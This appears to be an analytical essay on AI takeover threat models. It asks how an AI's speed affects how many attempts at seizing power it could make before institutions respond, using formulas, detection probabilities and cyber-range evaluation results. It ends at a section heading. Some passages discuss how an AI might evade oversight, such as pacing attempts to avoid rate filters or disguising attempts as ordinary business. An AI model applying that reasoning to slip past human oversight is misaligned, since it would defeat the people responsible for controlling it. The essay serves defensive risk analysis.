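# AI speed, human reaction time and the number of attempts an AI could make before people respond

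## What the question is and the terms it uses

Some people who study AI risk worry that a capable AI system might one day try to gain power that nobody gave it, over computers, money, weapons or governments. People have long made such attempts, and one thing that holds them back is that a failed attempt usually exposes the plotter, who therefore gets few tries and often only one. Officers whose coup fails, for example, tend to lose their commands, and often their freedom, before they can organise another.

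An AI that thinks much faster than people might be able to try something, see it fail, work out why and try something else while the people in charge were still reading the first alert. It might fit dozens of attempts into the time they need for one decision, and with enough attempts even a plan with a poor chance of working could succeed. The question about speed is how many real chances an AI would get if it wanted power. Whether it would want power is a separate dispute.

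### Terms

*Serial speed* is how fast one AI system completes steps that must follow one another. It is separate from the number of copies running at once. *Parallel attempts* are attempts that several copies or agents make at the same time, so none of them can learn from the others' results before it starts. *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 reading guide to a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, illustrates the difference with the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find the fact ten times sooner, but ten ordinary people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner than one. The difference is clearest when a search goes badly, because the fast searcher can use a failed query to choose the next one, while the ten people may all type much the same first query and get the same useless results.

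The other terms are easier to explain with an invented case, in which an AI emails a company employee under a false name to get a password to the company's accounts system.

*Attempt time* runs from the start of one attempt until the AI is ready to start the next. It consists of thinking time and waiting time. The AI spends *thinking time* choosing whom to write to, drafting the message and, afterwards, working out what the reply or the silence means. *Waiting time* is spent waiting for networks, machines, materials or people, and faster thinking does not shorten it. An AI that writes a hundred times faster than a person cuts ten minutes of drafting to six seconds, but it still has to wait for a reply from an employee who is at lunch.

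The *response window* runs from the first attempt until the institution has closed the route that the attempt used. It covers noticing, deciding and acting, so it ends when a company has, say, blocked the sender, warned its staff and required a second check on top of the password, not when somebody first becomes suspicious. An *effective retry* is a further attempt that starts inside the response window and has a real chance of succeeding where the earlier ones failed. A new pretext tried on somebody in another department who has heard no warning might count, but sending the same message again to the same wary employee would not. Without this distinction, any count of attempts is nearly meaningless, because a simple program can repeat a hopeless action thousands of times a minute.

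A *decision cycle* is one pass through noticing, interpreting, deciding and acting, by a person or an institution. The best-known model is the *OODA loop* (observe, orient, decide, act), developed by John Boyd, a US Air Force officer. One response window can include several decision cycles. For example, a company's help desk may mistake the first complaint for ordinary spam and do nothing, and only a second complaint, an hour later, may reach someone who recognizes what is happening.

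Some responses skip the cycle. A *preset response* is one that people set up in advance and that takes effect without a new human decision, such as an automatic trading halt on a stock exchange or a mail filter that blocks a sender after three complaints. *Superintelligence 5* gives an example of a partly preset response. If somebody steals chewing gum from a Target store, an employee can try to stop the thief as quickly as any individual could. The company has no new problem to solve at that moment because it worked out its procedures beforehand, perhaps over months or years, but the employee still has to decide to act.

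The last term, *breakout time*, comes from computer security and means the time an intruder takes to move from the first compromised computer to another. In the example, breakout time would start only once the AI had used the stolen password to get into a first machine. It measures how fast an intrusion spreads after one attempt has succeeded, and is easy to mistake for attempt time.

### The argument from speed

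Bostrom gave the idea its standard name in *Superintelligence* (2014), which defines a "speed superintelligence" as a system that can do everything a human mind can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. Bostrom's simplest case is a computer emulation of a human brain on fast hardware. At ten thousand times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The outside world would seem very slow to such a mind, so Bostrom infers that it would prefer to deal with digital objects, or with very small machines that move quickly. Bostrom therefore already accepts that fast thought does not make everything else fast.

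The book also contains a takeover scenario in which, unlike in the puzzle, speed helps the AI prepare for a single attempt. The AI spends a long covert phase hiding its abilities and perfecting a plan, and it acts openly only when it no longer needs secrecy. The scenario doesn't address what a weaker system could do after a first attempt had failed. Bostrom says more about human response when he discusses how quickly AI abilities might grow, which is distinct from how quickly an AI thinks. If AI went from human level to far beyond it in minutes, hours or days, people would have almost no chance to deliberate, and their fate would depend almost entirely on preparations already in place, which are preset responses in the terms defined above.

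Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for some two decades that superhuman AI could end in human extinction, brought the idea of AI speed to a wide audience in a March 2023 article for *TIME*. Yudkowsky told readers to imagine "an entire alien civilization, thinking at millions of times human speeds", which starts out inside computers and does not stay there for long, rather than a bookish program sending malicious emails. The article discusses humanity's attempts to make such a system safe, and argues that people who get this wrong the first time will not learn from the mistake, because they will be dead. It does not discuss how many attempts the AI would need or get, though it reads as if one would be enough.

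Yudkowsky and Nate Soares used a lower figure in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Transistors switch billions of times a second, while even unusually fast neurons fire about a hundred times a second, so transistors are at least ten million times faster. If matching one neural spike takes a thousand transistor operations, which is a generous allowance, the hardware is still ten thousand times faster. To a mind at that speed, they write, people would look like statues who spoke about one word per hour. This is an estimate of what hardware might allow, and whether any real system thinks that much faster than people would have to be measured. As an argument about retries, it has the same gap as the article. People that slow would be poor opponents, but the fast mind may still have to wait for their signature, reply or delivery.

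Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, used the picture to teach people about the danger in 2022. Critch had found that people who doubt the danger ask for one story of how AI goes wrong, think of a way to prevent it, and feel safe again until somebody tells them another. So Critch began showing them a slow-motion video in which people hardly move, then asking them to imagine a year in which AI systems all over the world made decisions and took actions ten million times faster than humans, so that the year would be ten million years for the machines. This version comes closest to a claim about retries, because its point is that blocking one route to disaster leaves many others. But in Critch's account, listeners block the routes one by one in conversation. Critch does not say that an AI would try them in turn, or what people would do after watching the first one fail. The comparison also speeds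 up actions along with decisions, and readers immediately objected that physical actions do not scale that way.

The most recent version, which also uses the most moderate numbers, is *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. It describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" made up of millions of copies of one model. Each copy is more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei adds that the response time of the physical world, or of other software, may slow the copies down. He then asks the reader to imagine being the national security adviser to a major state on the day such a country, with a population of 50 million, appears, and to assume that "for every cognitive action we can take, this country can take ten."

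Amodei does not explain how the figure of ten relates to the 10 to 100, or to a remark in the same passage that AI systems can run hundreds of times faster than people. It may be a deliberately cautious figure. An attempt at something as large as seizing a network or winning over an official takes many cognitive actions, with waits in between, so ten cognitive actions are not ten attempts. The essay combines serial speed with the number of copies, which can work separately or together, but Amodei does not explore how this affects retries. A million copies that all start at once make a million parallel attempts, but if the first alarm leads people to shut down the whole datacenter, the copies may get no second round in which to use what they learned.

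### The argument from warnings

An opposing view is that early failures help the defenders. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) examines the common claim that humanity must get AI safety right on the first critical try. Carlsmith places the critical point at which AIs have a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning roughly that they would succeed in killing or disempowering all humans if they tried. Before that point, a takeover attempt can fail, and Carlsmith writes that people might catch AIs in the act and learn from it.

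A company that discovers the false email can block only that trick, or it can conclude that the AI itself is untrustworthy and switch it off everywhere. Switching it off threatens the whole idea of retrying, because it removes the AI that would make the next attempt. But the company also gives up more by doing so, and people may hesitate to order it if the first incident looks minor or ambiguous.

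Carlsmith uses an example to show that the argument depends on time. One AI escapes from a laboratory and starts gathering power on servers in one country, and later another AI does the same in a second country, with no contact between them. If the escapes are six months apart, people may have dealt with the first and recovered full control before the second begins. If they are only a few days apart, people may face both at once. Carlsmith's example involves different systems, but the reasoning also applies to one system that tries again, in which case the gap between attempts is the attempt time. On this view, a fast AI is worrying because it might shrink that gap from six months to days, or from days to minutes.

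A visible first attempt alerts other AIs as well as people, a complication in the same essay that counts against the comfortable reading. Other AIs might join in because the disorder improves their own chances, or because they expect to be worse off once humans have caught and corrected the first one. A failure that warns people could therefore also prompt other AIs to act, bringing further attempts closer together when the defenders are busiest.

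Amodei also belongs partly in this camp. In the essay, he asks AI companies to disclose bad behaviour they observe in their models so that others can watch for it, and he argues for stronger rules if strong evidence of danger appears. This policy of learning from warnings is slow. Amodei expects the more specific laws to come over a period of years, which is a long time to take in responding to an opponent that works at even ten times human speed.

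In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Yudkowsky answers the optimists by arguing that a lesson can arrive too late to use. In his example, French planners before the 1940 invasion had left a gap in their fortifications at the Ardennes forest. They reckoned that a German army would need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through it, which would give them time to move troops into place. The Germans came through too fast for that plan to work. France could watch the invasion unfold, but whatever it learned came too late to save the campaign. The example supports the point about timing well, but it is weaker support for the point about retries, because the German breakthrough did not follow a string of failures in the same forest.

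In the same essay, Yudkowsky says that the number of tries makes an enormous difference to how hard any project is, and that programmers would achieve far less if they could compile their code only once. He means this as a warning to the people who build AI, but it applies equally to an AI that plots against them. If its first failure leads to its shutdown, it too must succeed on its first try, against opponents it cannot fully test in advance.

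### Three quantities

The two sides disagree less about logic than about three quantities, which they seldom state.

The attempt time is how long one attempt takes. As the AI thinks faster, this time shrinks almost proportionally if the attempt consists of running code on a machine the AI already controls, but hardly at all if a stranger has to answer a letter. The response window is the time before a response closes the route the AI is using. It can last a fraction of a second where a preset response is in place, or years where the only remedy is a new law. Together, the two times limit how many attempts the AI can make one after another, and the limit is simple to calculate once both are known.

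The remaining quantity is the value of a further attempt, defined as how much it increases the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. This depends on why the earlier attempts failed. An AI that cannot guess or steal the key it needs gains nothing from further attempts at the same lock. If a failure reveals something about the defences, the next attempt may be more likely to succeed, unless the defenders have learned more from the failure than the AI has.

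## How a speed advantage turns into a number of attempts

To count the attempts an AI could make one after another, divide the response window by the attempt time.

### Counting the attempts

Write *c* for the thinking time that one attempt would take at human speed, *s* for the number of times faster than a person the AI thinks, and *d* for the waiting time. The thinking takes *c*/*s* and the waiting still takes *d*, so

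attempt time = *c*/*s* + *d*.

In a response window of length *W*, the number of attempts is therefore

*N* = *W* / (*c*/*s* + *d*),

rounded down if only completed attempts count. As *s* grows, *c*/*s* shrinks towards zero but *d* stays where it is, so *N* can never exceed *W*/*d*.

In the example of the AI that emails employees to get a password, suppose each attempt would take a person 60 minutes of thinking, a reply takes 10 minutes to arrive, and the company blocks this method 24 hours after the first message.

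| Speed-up *s* | Thinking time | Attempt time | Attempts completed in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 minutes | 70 minutes | 20 |
| 10 | 6 minutes | 16 minutes | 90 |
| 100 | 36 seconds | 10.6 minutes | 135 |
| 1,000 | 3.6 seconds | 10.06 minutes | 143 |
| no limit | 0 | 10 minutes | 144 |

Going from human speed to ten times human speed more than quadruples the number of attempts. Increasing the speed from ten to a hundred times raises the number by only half, and going from a hundred to a thousand adds eight attempts. The gains start to shrink at around *s* = *c*/*d*, where thinking and waiting take equally long and the count is half its ceiling. Here that is only six times human speed, which gives 72 attempts.

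Suppose the response window is 14 days and each attempt needs a slower step, such as a bank's approval of a new account, which takes three days. A person who thinks for an hour before each three-day wait completes four attempts. An AI that thinks a million times faster also completes four, because five approvals would take 15 days.

Computer engineers know this pattern as Amdahl's law. In *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, Amdahl (1967) argued that extra processors speed up only the part of a job that they can share, so the rest soon takes up most of the time. In the modern version, given for instance in UMSL's course notes *Moore's Law*, the speed-up of the whole job can never exceed 1/(1 − *P*), where *P* is the share of the job that benefits. In the email example, thinking takes 60 of the 70 minutes, so *P* is 6/7, and even an AI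 that thought infinitely fast could make attempts only seven times as often as a person.

Once an AI is fast, it gains more from shorter waits than from more speed. At a hundred times human speed, cutting the wait from 10 minutes to 5 would raise the number of attempts a day from 135 to 257, while another tenfold gain in speed would raise it only to 143. An AI trying to act quickly would therefore do better to choose routes where answers come quickly. Defenders can reduce the number of attempts by lengthening the wait. If the company held every outside message for an hour before delivering it, the wait would be 70 minutes, and the AI at a hundred times human speed would be back to 20 attempts a day, the number a person could make without the hold.

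The formula treats thinking and waiting as if they never overlapped, but an AI can draft its next email while it waits for a reply. If all of its thinking fits into the wait, the attempt time falls to *d* and the count reaches its ceiling at a fairly modest speed. This works only for thinking that does not depend on the reply. The AI could also send 20 emails at once, which would make 2,880 in a day, but it would still have only 144 chances to read the replies and change its approach. *W*/*d* therefore limits the rounds of learning, not the number of parallel attempts.

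The AI could also use its speed to think longer about each attempt instead of making more of them. Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same size, and builders of parallel computers later objected that people who get more processors tend to take on bigger problems. An AI at a hundred times human speed could think for an hour before each email, as a person would, and still make 20 attempts a day. Each attempt would then have the equivalent of a hundred hours of human thought behind it. Whether that beats 135 hasty attempts depends on how much extra thought improves a plan, which the count does not measure.

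### When an attempt raises the alarm

So far *W* has been a fixed number of hours, so a faster AI can make more attempts within it. A fixed *W* suits an institution that checks on a schedule, for example because an administrator reads the logs every morning or an auditor comes on the last Friday of the month.

Many alarms work differently, because the attempt itself sets them off. An employee finds an email odd and reports it. Let *q* be the chance that somebody notices any one attempt. On average the AI makes 1/*q* attempts, including the one that gives it away, and its speed has no effect on that number. Speed matters only afterwards, during the reaction delay *R* between somebody noticing and the institution closing the route. The total is then about

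1/*q* + *R* / (*c*/*s* + *d*).

With *q* = 0.05, somebody notices after 20 attempts on average. If the thinking and waiting times are the same as before and the company takes two hours to react, the AI completes one more attempt in that time at human speed, 7 at ten times human speed and 11 at a hundred times. The totals are 21, 27 and 31, and no speed can raise the total above 32. A hundredfold speed advantage now increases the number of attempts by about half, whereas it multiplied the number almost sevenfold when the company responded after a fixed time. The main effect of the extra speed is that the AI is noticed sooner, after about three and a half hours instead of 23.

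The two sides seem to have different kinds of detection in mind. Yudkowsky and Soares's image of people as near-motionless statues fits an institution that checks at intervals, since a slow observer misses whatever happens between glances. Carlsmith's hope of catching AIs in the act fits an institution that has some chance of detecting each attempt. Real institutions have both kinds of detection. If the company also makes random checks, on average one a day, and each check would expose the AI, then an AI at human speed gets about 10 attempts before anyone notices, and one at a hundred times human speed gets 17 or 18. The faster AI can make more attempts between random checks, but its speed doesn't help it avoid suspicious employees.

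The number of attempts an AI makes before someone notices also varies widely around the average of 20. In one case in twenty, somebody notices the first attempt. In more than a third of cases, the AI makes 20 attempts without anyone noticing. In about one case in twenty it makes 58, so a defender who plans for the average will sometimes face about three times as many attempts as expected.

*q* may also change as the AI speeds up. A burst of emails within a few minutes looks stranger than the same emails spread over a month, and a mail filter can react to the rate alone. Where defenders watch for unusual bursts, an AI may do better to slow down, which gives up some of its speed advantage. But an AI that makes each attempt look like ordinary business might push *q* close to zero, and the number of attempts would then depend on the time available again.

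The formula lets a defender compare remedies. Against the AI at a hundred times human speed, doubling *q* to 10% would remove 10 of the 31 attempts, and a preset response that closed the route as soon as anybody noticed would remove 11. Against an AI at human speed, doubling *q* would still remove 10, but the preset response would remove only one. Preset responses therefore become more valuable as the attacker gets faster.

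### What one more attempt is worth

Thirty-one attempts may be worth a great deal or nothing. In the simplest case every attempt has the same chance *p* of success, and the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance that all *N* attempts fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* times, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If *p* is 1%, 20 attempts give an 18% chance of success and 135 attempts give 74%. A plan that fails 99 times in 100 thus becomes more likely than not to work, with no improvement in the plan. But the benefit of speed depends heavily on how people find out. If each attempt has a 5% chance of being noticed, with the two-hour delay, the same hundredfold speed-up raises the chance of success only from about 18% to about 26%. Each further attempt also adds less than the one before. The first adds one percentage point, and the 136th adds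 about a quarter of a point, because by then the AI has probably succeeded already.

The formula is unforgiving when *p* is tiny. At one in a million, 135 attempts give roughly one chance in 7,400.

A low *p* can also mean two different things, and the difference matters more as the number of attempts grows. Every route might have a 1% chance of working on each attempt, or half of all routes might be impossible, because the lock has no flaw or the official cannot be bribed, while the other half work 2% of the time. The average chance on a single try is 1% either way. If the AI picks one route and sticks to it, its chance of having succeeded after 20 attempts is similar in the two cases, at 18% and 17%. After 135 attempts, the chance is 74% if every route can work and 47% if half cannot. In the second case it never passes 50%, however many attempts the AI makes, because repeated attempts on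 an impossible route are not effective retries.

After 135 failures on one route, the chance that the route is possible at all has dropped from 50% to about 6%, and the next attempt has only about a 0.1% chance of success. A sensible AI would notice this and switch routes much earlier. If it picks a new route at random for every attempt, the 50% limit no longer holds and the simple formula applies again. So an AI with many different routes gains far more from its speed than one with a single route, provided that one failure does not lead people to close all of them.

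Language models show the effect of mixed difficulty clearly. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) gave models up to 10,000 independent, parallel tries at each problem in sets of mathematics and programming tasks, and counted a problem as solved if any try was right. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% with one try and 56% with 250, which beat the best single-try result of any system at the time, 43%. The models and scores are long out of date, but the way success rose with more tries is still useful.

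The gain from 15.9% to 56% is much smaller than the simple formula predicts. If every fault had had the same 15.9% chance of being fixed on each try, 25 tries would have fixed nearly 99% of them. The gap was even larger for Gemma-2B, a small Google model, which solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one try and 7.1% with 10,000. Equal chances would have given about 86%. The Pythia models, a family of small research models, solved none of those problems even with 10,000 tries each, so the problems were practically impossible for them. Brown and colleagues suspect that these models had seen too little code in training.

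Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained why the totals rise so slowly in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. The simple formula holds for each single problem, so the chance that every try fails shrinks by the same factor with each new try, which is exponential decay. They found this pattern in the 128 mathematics problems they checked. But the average over many problems follows a power law, in which each doubling of the number of tries cuts the remaining failures by the same factor. The negative logarithm of the average success rate, which is close to the failure rate when failures are rare, falls in proportion to *k*^(−*b*), where *k* is the number of tries and *b* is a constant.

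The very hard problems cause this. Suppose that the chances of success on a single try are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across problems. The average chance is 50%, and the share of problems still unsolved after *k* tries is 1/(*k* + 1), which is 9% after ten tries. If every problem had a 50% chance, ten tries would leave only 0.1% unsolved. With the even spread, the easy problems are solved quickly and those with chances near zero remain unsolved. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the power law appears exactly when the distribution of chances behaves like a power law near zero. The number of nearly impossible problems then determines the exponent *b*, and the more of them there are, the more slowly further tries reduce the unsolved share.

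Their analysis also shows that *p* is hard to measure when it is small. If a model fails 10,000 times, its chance of success might be one in 50,000 or zero, and we can't tell which from the failures alone. Estimating the danger of a million attempts therefore requires an assumption about chances too small to observe. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve to the chances they could measure and extended it towards zero, which worked well on their data. Doing the same for attempts at seizing power would be bold, because nobody has a collection of comparable problems.

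### Learning, burnt routes and warned defenders

How much an AI can learn from a failed attempt depends on what the failure reveals. For example, a lock with three dials of ten digits each has a thousand combinations. If the lock gives no sign until all three digits are right, each failure rules out only one combination, and the AI may need all thousand tries. If each dial clicks at its correct digit, the AI can find the digits one at a time, in at most 30 tries.

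Avoiding repeated failures helps little at the start. If one of a hundred possible passwords is correct, 20 random guesses that may repeat have an 18% chance of finding it, and 20 guesses without repetition have a 20% chance. Failures help far more when the AI learns more from them. If *p* starts at 1% and the AI learns enough from each failure to add one percentage point to *p* for the next attempt, 20 attempts give a 90% chance of success.

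In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested how much current models learn from failing. They ran the tests at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. They gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, up to 999 submissions per task on five sets of hard tasks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. In half of the runs, the models received feedback after each submission, either a partial score on the medical questions or a right-or-wrong result on the other tasks. In the other half, they received only confirmation that the system had saved their answer.

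Further submissions raised success on all five sets, by between 6 and 17 percentage points. Most of the gain came early. The models achieved 90% of their total gain within three submissions on the mathematics and medical tasks, and within three or four on one of the software sets. The longest useful series was about 14 submissions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, further submissions added 25 points with feedback and 9 without. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, feedback reduced the number of submissions needed for 90% of the gain from 14 to 5.

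The models often began repeating themselves, and the researchers stopped a run when a separate model judged that three submissions in a row amounted to the same answer. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, about 31% of the runs with feedback never reached a correct solution, and almost all of these were stopped for repetition with most of their allowed attempts unused. These models were allowed to try 999 times but made only a handful of effective retries. This is evidence against estimating the number of effective attempts by simply multiplying speed by time, though it comes from models that newer ones have since overtaken. On two of the five sets of tasks, the newer models in the test gained less from resubmitting, apparently because they got more right the first time.

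McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten shorter, independent runs that used the same total amount of computing. The ten runs did much better on the medical questions and on Humanity's Last Exam, where success rose from 42% to 61%. They gained only 3 to 6 points on the mathematics and software tasks, where a model uses tools to work through a problem. The advantage of the short runs shrank in newer models, and three of the newest did worse on the mathematics tasks with ten short runs than with one long one. An attempt to gain power would probably be more like the tool-using tasks, since each step would depend on the result of the last. If so, running a million copies would help less than one might expect from their number, and serial speed would help more.

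But feedback is seldom as clear outside a test. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in mid-2026, reports that the gains from extra computing appear strongest where an agent can check its own work, as in code, cyber tasks and mathematics. They may be weaker where feedback is absent, late or noisy. Brown and colleagues had earlier found that correct answers were hard to identify even when a model produced them. With 10,000 tries at each mathematics problem, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced a right answer for 98% of the problems, but the usual methods for selecting one answer chose correctly only about 41% of the time. An AI that tries a password knows within a second whether it worked, while one that tries to win over a minister may get a polite reply and not know for months what it meant.

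Defenders also learn from failed attempts. A failure may close off the route it used, as when the company changes the stolen password, and it may put people on guard against similar tricks. Both effects lower *p* for later attempts, which weakens the argument from speed much more than it seems to. Suppose *p* again starts at 1%, but each failure cuts the next attempt's chance of success by a tenth. The total chance of success is then about 8% after 20 attempts and just under 10% after 135, and it never exceeds 10% however many attempts follow. If each failure halves the chance, the total stays below 2%. In general, an AI with endless attempts is certain to succeed eventually only if the sum of the chances of its successive attempts grows without limit.

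Defenders do not always close the route an intruder used, though. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie*, by the security researcher who stopped the WannaCry computer worm in 2017, describes how companies often fail to replace stolen login details because doing so would interrupt the people or software using them. The security team wipes the computer that raised the alarm, but the intruder has already used the same details to move to another one. An intruder the company does remove can use them to come back. In such a company, the intruder loses little from the first failure and starts the next attempt from a better position. The response window also stays open, even if somebody has dealt with the alert.

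So whether *p* rises or falls after a failure depends on whether the AI or the defenders learn more from it, and on who can act on it sooner. Speed therefore gives the AI an advantage that isn't reflected in the number of attempts. If the AI can read the result and try a variation within minutes, it can act on what it learned before a warning has reached anyone, and *p* may rise over the first several attempts and then fall sharply. If each attempt takes three days, the defenders have that long to spread the warning each time.

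### Repeated attempts on a simulated company network

The closest thing to a measured *p* for a whole attack comes from AISI's "cyber ranges", simulated networks on which AI agents attempt an intrusion from start to finish. One, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 computers. The AI starts with access to the network, and the attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

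AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write, and the results were still improving when the budget ran out.

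Later results were better. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10, which the earlier version had failed to complete. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10, although Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) had reported the institute's first figure as 2. In July, AISI's US government counterpart, CAISI (2026), published a joint assessment with AISI that counted four publicly released models that had completed The Last Ones. The two best did so in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, completed it in 1 of 10.

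These rates are rough because there were so few attempts. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, but that is still well above the 1% in the worked example. If *p* is 30% and the attempts are independent, three attempts give a 66% chance of at least one success and six give 88%. If *p* is 70%, two attempts give 91%. At these rates, the four attempts that fit into a fortnight of three-day waits would probably be enough, and an AI would not need 135.

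MalwareTech draws the opposite lesson from the April result, pointing out that the best offensive model available failed 70% of the time on a network that AISI had deliberately made vulnerable and left undefended. MalwareTech estimates that one attempt costs between $2,500 and $12,500, and concludes that a criminal could hire several people for the price of one success. The best models have since cut the failure rate to between 30% and 40%, and MalwareTech's own cost estimate looks high. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, a full 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a much weaker model. Mythos Preview costs more than those models, but at anything near these prices, money would not keep an attacker from trying again.

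An AI that cuts its attempts short to fit in more of them may complete none. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones on fewer than 30 million tokens, so an attacker who divided 100 million tokens into four attempts of 25 million would have failed four times. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports that on a set of shorter tasks, each doubling of the tokens allowed per attempt raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Longer attempts keep helping, but each further gain takes twice as many extra tokens as the last. The number of tokens used per success falls at first as the budget grows and later rises again, because some runs have already made a fatal mistake or reached a dead end, and more tokens only prolong them. An AI with a limited window therefore does best to abandon an unsuccessful attempt and start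 again at some point that is neither very early nor at the very end.

All these figures measure *p* on ranges with no active defenders and few of the usual security tools, where a model faces no penalty for an action that would set off an alarm. On a real network, defenders might have responded to the seven failures of April by cutting off the intruder's access, or they might have left the alerts unread. The tests provide no data for estimating *q*. AISI said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, but its blog's list of publications up to 26 October 2026 includes no results from them.

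## How fast AI systems think and act

The worked examples so far assumed a speed-up *s* of 10, 100 or 1,000 times human speed. Figures in public debate range from Amodei's ten to Critch's ten million, too wide a range to be very useful. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 narrow it a great deal, although the speed-up varies greatly with the kind of work.

### How a language model produces text

A language model writes one token at a time, and a token averages about three-quarters of an English word. To produce a token, the model passes the text so far through a stack of layers, each of which works on the output of the one below, and picks the next token from the resulting probabilities. It then adds that token to the text and starts again. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the model cannot start one until it has finished the one before. It can process all the tokens of an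 existing document in parallel, so it reads much faster than it writes.

Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, worked out what limits how fast a model can produce tokens. For every new token, the chips have to fetch the model's parameters (the billions of numbers fixed during training) from memory and do about two arithmetic operations with each. The time per token is the longer of the fetching time and the arithmetic time, and when a chip serves few users at once, fetching takes longer. Llama 3 70B, for example, has 70 billion parameters. If they are stored at one byte each on a single Nvidia H100, which reads at most 3.3 trillion bytes a second, one pass over them takes at least 21 milliseconds, so the model can produce at most about 47 tokens a second.

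Several chips can each read a share of the parameters at the same time, but they then have to exchange partial results about four times in every layer. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so each token requires 320 exchanges, one after another. By Erdil's figures, each exchange takes at least 6.8 microseconds, plus about 4 more to launch the next calculation. These delays alone add up to 3.5 milliseconds per token, which would keep the model below 290 tokens a second even if memory were infinitely fast. They also grow with the number of chips, so past a certain point adding chips slows the model down. In Erdil's full calculation, the best number of chips for this model is 24, which gives about 150 tokens a second.

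Engineers can partly get around the one-token-at-a-time limit with *speculative decoding*, in which a small, fast model drafts the next several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model can check them together because the draft already exists, and it keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects. Erdil finds that Llama 3.1 405B runs about twice as fast at the same cost if it accepts 80% of the drafted tokens.

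As a rule of thumb, a model's speed falls with the square root of its number of parameters, so a model four times as large runs half as fast. A long history also slows a model down, because the chips reread a stored record of the earlier text for every new token. Erdil calculates that with 100,000 tokens of history, Mistral Large 2 needs 36 billion bytes of this record per user for each new token. The model itself takes up 244 billion bytes, but one reading of it serves all users, so with more than about seven users the chips read more data from the records than from the model. An AI agent that has worked on a task for hours is therefore likely to run more slowly, or cost more, than it did at the start.

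Providers could run most models faster than they do. They process many users' requests together, so that each time the chips read the model's parameters, they use them for every request in the batch. This makes each token cheaper but generates each user's text more slowly.

### Speeds in late 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and has since replaced it with GPT-6.2 Astra. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the independent testing company Artificial Analysis measured the model's output at 45 to 49 tokens a second. According to OpenAI's announcement, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's Fast mode runs up to twice as fast at twice the price. Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)* reports a median of 84 tokens a second for live traffic through Vercel's servers.

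Specialised hardware gives much larger speedups. Cerebras makes each of its processors from a whole wafer of silicon, so less data has to leave the chip. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a service on Cerebras hardware that runs GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, at up to 750 tokens a second, 14 times its standard speed.

Smaller models are faster still. Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* reports over 1,000 tokens a second for a scaled-down coding model. NVIDIA cites a median of 3,431 tokens a second for Gemma 4 31B, a mid-sized Google model, on its Groq 3 LPX chips, which schedule data exchanges in advance and overlap them with the arithmetic. This targets the delays that Erdil found most limiting. AI := Driven's *AI Model Comparison* (2026), a third-party source, gives the highest figure, 17,000 tokens a second, for a small, old model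 on a chip made by Taalas.

The table below converts these speeds to words per minute, assuming three-quarters of a word per token, and compares them with speech at 160 words a minute. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), a survey of how fast people take in and put out information, uses this figure as the recommended rate for narration.

| Model and service | Tokens per second | Words per minute | Multiple of speech |
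|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | 47 | 2,100 | 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Fast | 84 | 3,800 | 24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | 750 | 34,000 | 210 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | 1,000 | 45,000 | 280 |
| Gemma 4 31B on Groq 3 LPX | 3,431 | 154,000 | 965 |
| Llama 3.1 8B on Taalas | 17,000 | 765,000 | 4,800 |

The upper rows matter most for a plot against capable people. Llama 3.1 8B can generate a novel's length of text in seconds, but it could not plan a serious intrusion no matter how fast it ran.

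### From fast text to finished work

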